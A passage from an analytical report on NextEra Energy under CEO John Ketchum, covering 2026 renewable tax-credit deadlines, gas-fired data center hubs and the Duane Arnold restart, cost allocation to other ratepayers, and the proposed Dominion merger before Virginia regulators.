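Ketchum did not mention the notice in his prepared remarks on the October call. According to the *Earnings call transcript*, he said NextEra had received "a constructive outcome on federal tax credits" that summer and expected credits for its renewable plans through 2030. To qualify for that extra year under the four-year rule, a project due to finish in 2030 would have to start between January 1 and July 4, 2026, which would subject it to the limits on foreign equipment. Ketchum added that NextEra's suppliers were ready to comply. In January he said construction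 had begun on the projects planned through 2029, which suggests that some of the 2030 projects had not yet started.

The 5% test came back too late to help many developers. On June 6, 2026, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly struck down the Treasury notice as "arbitrary and capricious", according to National Law Review's *The 5% Safe Harbor May Be Back, But Questions Remain* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *U.S. District Court Vacates IRS Notice Eliminating Five Percent Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that environmental groups, a city, a tribal corporation and a consulting firm had brought the case.

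Developers had four weeks left to use the ruling before the July 4 deadline. NAESCO's *Court Vacates IRS Notice 2025-42* (2026) warned that the government would probably appeal and that any appeal would almost certainly outlast the deadline. If the ruling were reversed, a developer who had relied on the 5% test alone could lose the credit. *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance* (Acharya, 2026) described developers as already racing to start construction.

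### What followed the July 2026 deadline

Gasilov (2026) wrote in *What Gets Solar Built After the Tax Credits?* that American utility-scale solar "split into two eras" on July 4, 2026, and that solar projects now get built when they have a signed customer. By that measure, NextEra started the new era well, with more than 36 gigawatts of signed projects.

NextEra's sales have held up since the deadline. Energy Resources added 3.7 GW of renewables and storage to its backlog in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. It had added about 4 GW in the first quarter and 3.6 GW in the second. The nine-month total of 11.3 GW puts it slightly ahead of its pace in 2025, when it signed a record 13.5 GW. This fits Ketchum's prediction that NextEra would take business from weaker rivals, though rising demand could explain it equally well.

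The sales figures are also a poor test of the wind and solar rules because they include batteries. The OBBBA kept full credits for storage projects that begin construction by the end of 2033, subject to the foreign-equipment limits. Batteries made up 2 GW of the 3.6 GW that NextEra signed in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Nextera Energy Inc Earnings Call* (2026).

NextEra's figures show little sign that the deadline sped up wind and solar construction. Energy Resources put a record 7.2 GW into operation in 2025, but NextEra as a whole, including FPL, added about 8.7 GW, the same as in 2024. Energy Resources' battery additions more than doubled in 2025, to over 2 GW, so NextEra's other additions must have fallen by more than 1 GW. FPL expected to install about 900 MW of solar in 2026, roughly what it had installed in the first quarter of 2025 alone.

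The law's design may explain this, since it rewarded developers for starting by July 2026 and then gave them years to finish. The pressure to complete projects should grow as the end-of-2027 deadline approaches for late starters, and again in 2029 and 2030 for protected projects. In November 2026 the research firm GlobalData warned that projects missing key milestones could lose federal support, adding to the pressure on developers to speed up delivery (Power Technology's *US tax credit transition to reshape wind and solar outlook, GlobalData says* (2026)).

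NextEra says it is protected through 2030, the latest the four-year rule allows. Its earnings targets run to 2035, so to meet them after 2030 it will need customers willing to pay for wind and solar without the credits, or more income from batteries, gas and its regulated businesses.

### Whether Ketchum changed his mind

Ketchum called the House bill unworkable but the final law "constructive." These views were consistent because the final law was considerably milder. It gave developers a year to begin construction instead of 60 days, and most could still sell their credits.

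In January 2026, Ketchum still described renewables as the cheapest and fastest way to meet customers' immediate needs. NextEra's public image has changed more than his argument has. SEJ's *How the World’s Largest Electric Company Fell Quiet on Renewable Energy* (2026) reports that the company boasted for years of being a "leading clean energy company" but stopped emphasizing this as political opposition grew.

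The larger change was in his audience and subject. In June he was warning politicians about the country's power supply, and in July he was reassuring shareholders about NextEra's profits. His change of tone was mainly meant for investors, and the evidence supports his reassurance as far as NextEra's own credits go. But it does not answer his earlier warning, because NextEra builds only about a tenth of the new capacity he says the country needs each year. If smaller developers drop out as he expects, NextEra will face less competition, but the country will have fewer companies building the power he says it needs.

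## What is NextEra building for data centers, and who does Ketchum say should pay?

NextEra's largest data center projects are gas plants. By October 2026, it had signed agreements for three federally backed sites with a total of about 16.5 GW of gas generation. It had also signed a contract to sell Google power from a restarted nuclear plant. Ketchum says NextEra can serve data centers without raising other customers' bills. Virginia regulators are weighing a version of that promise because NextEra wants to buy Dominion Energy, the utility at the center of the country's data center boom.

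### How a data center hub works

A data center hub is a site where NextEra plans to develop power generation together with one or more large data centers. NextEra builds the customer's power supply so that the customer doesn't have to wait for the local utility to find enough. Utility Dive reported that Ketchum said on the October 2025 earnings call that NextEra could attract customers with renewables and batteries, which it can install quickly, and add gas later. NextEra could also build the transmission lines and gas pipelines that a campus needs.

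This applies the bridge argument to a single site. Solar panels and batteries could help the first buildings open within a year or two, and a gas plant would later supply firm capacity for the whole campus. But batteries cannot power a data center through a long winter night, so such a hub would still need a grid connection or some gas power in its first years.

NextEra aims to supply 15 GW to large loads by 2035, or 30 GW or more in its high case. In October 2026 it was discussing 30 possible hub sites and expected 40 by the end of the year, but these are not orders. Its announced projects are at very different stages.

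| Project | Generation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW nuclear | Google has a 25-year contract; restart planned by early 2029 |
| Anderson County, Texas | 5.2 GW gas | Funding agreements signed; completion planned for 2032 |
| Southwest Pennsylvania | 4.3 GW gas | Funding agreements signed; completion planned for 2032 |
| Third federal hub | About 6.5 to 7 GW gas | Agreement signed |
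| Paducah, Kentucky | 4.6 GW | Plans announced in July 2026 |

NextEra and the investment firm Brookfield plan to develop a $100 billion data center campus on a US Department of Energy site in Paducah, according to *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* (Patel, 2026). Even without this campus, the three federal hubs would exceed the 15 GW target if NextEra completed them in full. However, a government's agreement to fund a power plant is weaker evidence of demand than a data center's contract to buy the power.

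### Duane Arnold and Google

Google's contract for power from Duane Arnold is the firmest of these deals. The plant started up in 1975 and closed in August 2020. After a visit, Ketchum said it was as if NextEra had "put a lock on the door" and could now open it again, though he acknowledged that the plant needed work, S&P Global reported. NextEra would not say what the restart would cost. Iowa regulators had approved the restart by July 2026, according to *NextEra aims to cash in on surging power demand from data centers* (Storrow, 2026).

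Ketchum expects the plant to raise adjusted earnings per share by as much as 16 cents a year, on average, over its first ten years. NextEra has about 2.1 billion shares, so that would be as much as roughly $335 million a year. The company expects the plant to qualify for federal nuclear production credits, so taxpayers would pay part of the cost of supplying Google.

Duane Arnold is still the best example of what Ketchum promises. Google's money is bringing back a plant that would otherwise stay closed, which adds to the electricity supply instead of competing for power other customers already use. NextEra cannot repeat this often because, as Ketchum has said, the country has few closed reactors that could be restarted.

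### The federal gas hubs

The Texas and Pennsylvania hubs came out of a trade deal in which Japan committed to invest $550 billion in the United States. Utility Dive reported that the Commerce Department put the cost of the Texas project at $16 billion and the Pennsylvania project at $17 billion. The US and Japanese governments would own the plants, and NextEra would build and operate them.

NextEra Energy (2026) announced in August that it had signed definitive agreements with both governments for up to 10 GW. The agreements released $3.3 billion, which Penrod reported would go toward turbines and other equipment with long delivery times. The first generating capacity could start up by the end of 2028, according to Modern Power Systems' *NextEra lands $3.3bn funding for 10 GW US gas generation buildout*.

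The third hub appears to be Project Star, a $22.3 billion campus in Encinal, Texas, backed by South Korea. NextEra is developing it with Related Companies and Lewis Energy Group, according to NextEra Energy's *The United States Department of Commerce and the Government of the Republic* (2026). The deals for the three hubs are signed commitments, but their initial funding is $5.7 billion, about a tenth of the combined cost of $55.3 billion.

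Both hubs would cost more per kilowatt than the $2,600 to $2,800 Ketchum estimated for a new gas plant in April 2025. The Texas hub would cost about $3,080 per kilowatt, based on $16 billion for 5.2 GW, and the Pennsylvania hub about $3,950. The hub budgets may include items his estimate left out, such as pipelines or grid connections, but there is no sign in them that he was exaggerating the cost of gas plants.

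Government ownership also changes who carries the risk. If NextEra owned the plants and the data centers never came, its shareholders would bear the loss. Under the federal arrangement, much of that loss would presumably fall on the two governments, and NextEra would mainly risk losing the income it expected from building and running the plants.

### More gas than renewables?

Marcellus Drilling News counts more than 18 GW of gas-fired capacity among the 20-odd GW that NextEra plans for data centers. That is plausible, since *NextEra Energy Secures $5.7B for Federal Gas Hubs Serving AI Demand* (Jennifer L, 2026) puts the three federal hubs at 16.5 GW, and less than 2 GW of gas elsewhere would bring the total to 18 GW.

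NextEra is still not mainly a gas developer. Its backlog of renewables and storage, which 24/7 Wall St. put at roughly 36.7 GW, is about twice the 20 GW figure. That backlog also serves utilities, cities and technology companies that buy power without building a hub, so the 20 GW covers only part of what NextEra is doing for data centers.

The gas plants would probably supply more energy than the backlog, though. If 18 GW of gas plants ran 80% of the time, they would supply an average of about 14 GW. If the whole backlog were wind and solar farms producing 30% of their maximum, it would supply an average of 11 GW. Its actual average would be lower because part of the backlog is batteries.

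The timing mostly fits the bridge argument, since NextEra is signing renewables and storage at a record pace now and most of the gas would arrive between 2029 and 2032. But if the first gas capacity starts up by the end of 2028, the bridge at that site would need to last only about two years, not the seven Ketchum described in June 2025.

The power mix at the hubs departs more clearly from what Ketchum told investors. He said renewables and batteries would come first and gas would follow, but the federal hubs are gas projects from the start. NextEra is most likely building what its backers want to fund. That is consistent with an all-of-the-above policy, but it weakens the claim that renewables are the natural first choice for a customer that needs power quickly.

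### What became of Real Zero

In June 2022, a few months after Ketchum became chief executive, NextEra set a goal called "Real Zero". It planned to eliminate carbon emissions from its operations by 2045 without buying offsets, which are payments for emission cuts made elsewhere. The plan relied on a huge expansion of solar and batteries, and on converting FPL's gas plants to run on hydrogen made with clean electricity.

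The new gas plants are very hard to reconcile with that goal. Ketchum says the plants NextEra builds last 30 to 40 years, so one completed in 2032 would run until at least 2062. To meet the 2045 date, NextEra would have to convert it to hydrogen, capture its emissions or close it after 13 years. Efficient gas plants totaling 18 GW would emit roughly 45 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year if they ran 80% of the time. Government ownership might let NextEra leave those emissions out of its own total, but it wouldn't reduce them.

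Real Zero, whatever its formal status, no longer seems to guide what NextEra builds. The company has also stopped emphasizing its clean energy credentials, and Marcellus Drilling News reports that it spent more than $1 billion in 2026 buying into shale wells.

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, gave a mixed response to Ketchum's message in March 2025, well before the federal hubs. The hubs make his argument harder for environmentalists to accept, because someone who cares mainly about emissions could agree with his case for building renewables now but object to gas plants that will run into the 2060s.

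### How a data center can raise other customers' bills

NextEra said in March 2026 that the Texas and Pennsylvania hubs would serve data centers and factories without raising household electricity costs, according to RTTNews' *NextEra Energy Secures Approval For 10GW Of Gas Projects*. Whether that is possible depends on how the costs are divided.

Suppose a utility has 10 GW of older plants that cost an average of $800 per kilowatt, or $8 billion in total. It then builds a 1 GW plant for $2.6 billion to serve a new data center, which raises the average cost to about $964 per kilowatt. If every customer pays the average, existing customers pay about 20% more toward power plants, though they use no more electricity. If the data center pays the full $2.6 billion, existing customers pay the same as before.

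The data center also has to stay open long enough to repay the $2.6 billion. If the utility planned to recover that in equal amounts over 30 years but the data center closed after five, about $2.2 billion would remain unpaid. Spread over six million customer accounts, roughly the number FPL has, that would be about $360 each, before any return to shareholders.

Large-load tariffs, which are separate rates for the biggest customers, are meant to prevent both problems. They typically require a long contract, a minimum payment even if the customer uses little power, and a financial guarantee in case it leaves. Florida has adopted such rates, though Storrow describes them as a way to attract data centers by making it easier to connect. The two aims can conflict, since stricter terms protect households better but give developers more reason to choose another state.

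Hubs offer other customers stronger protection in principle, because the new plants serve particular customers and their costs stay out of a utility's general rates. But data centers can still affect other people's bills through the market. By a rough estimate, 18 GW of gas plants running 80% of the time would burn about 2% of current US gas production, which would push up other utilities' fuel prices somewhat. Hubs also compete with utilities for turbines and skilled workers. Scarce supply has already raised the prices NextEra gets when it renews contracts on existing projects, and some of the buyers are utilities that pass the cost on to their customers.

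A well-designed tariff can make a data center pay for its own power plant, but the broader promise that nobody else's bill will rise is much harder to keep.

### What Florida's record can and can't prove

Ketchum's main evidence is FPL. In July 2026 he told investors that Florida had grown for 20 straight years and that NextEra had managed the growth by "investing in new generation while keeping bills affordable" (Tomich, 2026, *NextEra boss points to Florida as what to expect*). NextEra executives said FPL's average residential bill was 30% below the national average, according to Storrow.

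US Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia drew the opposite conclusion in his *8.4 Letter to the Virginia State Corporation Commission of Nextera Merger* (2026), arguing that Virginians could not afford a company with a record of "excessive rate increases". He cited a November 2025 Associated Press report that described FPL's latest rate increase as one of the largest in Florida's history.

Both claims can be true, because a bill can rise quickly and still be below average. But neither is much help in predicting how data centers will affect bills. Much of Florida's past growth came from new residents, and FPL could build plants for them before the cost of a gas plant roughly tripled. Most of the data centers are still to come. In July 2026 NextEra expected 8 GW of large loads to connect in Florida by 2032, more than four times the peak demand of Orlando's city utility. Its earlier forecast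 was 6 GW. No one will know whether Florida's tariffs work until those customers connect.

### The Dominion merger

In May 2026 NextEra agreed to buy Dominion for about $67 billion, almost entirely in stock. NextEra's shareholders would own 74.5% of the combined company, which would be the largest regulated electric utility in the country. Ketchum argued that greater scale would lower costs over time. The companies also said their combined potential demand from large-load customers would exceed 130 GW. That is about twice what the industry estimates new data centers will need nationwide by around 2030, so many of those projects are unlikely to open soon, if at all.

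To win approval, the companies first offered about $2.25 billion in bill credits for Dominion customers in Virginia, North Carolina and South Carolina, according to Williams Mullen's *Dominion and NextEra file joint petition Virginia SCC approval merger*. A commentator quoted by Virginia Business pointed out that the credits were temporary and said rates would "inevitably go up" afterward.

The State Corporation Commission (SCC), which regulates Virginia's utilities, decides whether to approve the merger in that state. By law, the companies must show that the merger will not impair or jeopardize adequate service at "just and reasonable rates". In October the commission's staff concluded that the companies had not shown this and advised the commission not to approve the deal as filed, according to All Virginia News' *SCC staff* (2026).

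The staff worried most about the part of NextEra that develops projects outside regulated utilities. At the end of 2025, that business had $65.8 billion of debt, or 77% of its total financing, compared with 39% at FPL. That much debt leaves less room to absorb losses, so if the projects did badly, the parent might take more cash out of Dominion's Virginia utility, leaving less for power lines and plants. Customers could therefore be hurt by these projects even if every data center paid its own bill.

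The staff said it would not oppose the merger if the companies accepted extra protections. These included an independent board for the Virginia utility, limits on the dividends it could pay its parent, and a separate legal entity to shield it from a NextEra bankruptcy. The staff also wanted the companies to keep Virginia employment at current levels for ten years.

### The demand for a rate freeze

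Governor Abigail Spanberger went further on October 19, asking the commission to freeze base residential rates for six years, triple the monthly bill credits, and reject the merger unless it came with binding guarantees. According to *Spanberger Calls for Six-Year Electricity Rate Freeze* (2026), a release from her office, she was "deeply skeptical" of the deal and the first Virginia governor to intervene in a case before the commission.

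Two days later Ketchum told analysts he looked forward to "prosecuting this case". The companies then accepted some of the proposed protections but rejected the rate and staffing freezes, according to *Dominion-NextEra accept some proposed protections in merger case* (Heckt, 2026). Their latest offer included a residential credit of about $10 a month for four years, or $480 in all, and five years of job protection for Dominion employees, according to *Packed SCC hearing draws public comment on proposed $67B Dominion–NextEra merger* (All Virginia News, 2026).

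A credit costs shareholders a fixed amount however much rates later rise, while a freeze would make them bear any increase in the costs that base rates cover. If Ketchum is right that scale lowers costs and that data centers pay their own way, a freeze should cost NextEra relatively little. The companies' refusal suggests that they expect costs to rise, though not necessarily because of data centers. Storms, inflation and aging equipment also raise costs, and a utility that could not recover those costs might put off necessary work.

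The merger case may not settle who pays for data centers. *NextEra-Dominion merger hearings kick off with focus on scope* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that when the formal hearing opened in November, Joe Reid, a lawyer for the companies, argued that the case was "simply not the one to litigate" whether data centers and other customers paid their fair share. His legal point was reasonable, since regulators normally divide costs among customers in rate cases. But leaving the question out means Virginians must judge the merger without a ruling on one of its most important likely effects.

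### After the November elections

*2026 Q3 earnings roundup* (Lutz, 2026) describes how utility executives who had been promoting their data center pipelines began to stress other sources of growth and their concern about affordability after the November 2026 elections. NextEra had reported its results before the vote, on October 21, when Ketchum was still telling investors about 30 to 40 possible hubs.

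Ketchum took the stand in Virginia for the last time on November 24, after a week of testimony on the Dominion merger, and set out his promises to the state's customers (Locke, 2026, *NextEra CEO lays out promises to Virginians in final Dominion merger testimony*). Virginia's regulators were still considering the case on December 2 (The Connection, 2026, *State Regulators Weigh Dominion-NextEra Deal*). If they do not act by January 11, 2027, the merger automatically receives the state's approval. NextEra also needs approval from North Carolina, South Carolina and federal regulators, and it expects to complete the purchase in the second half of 2027.
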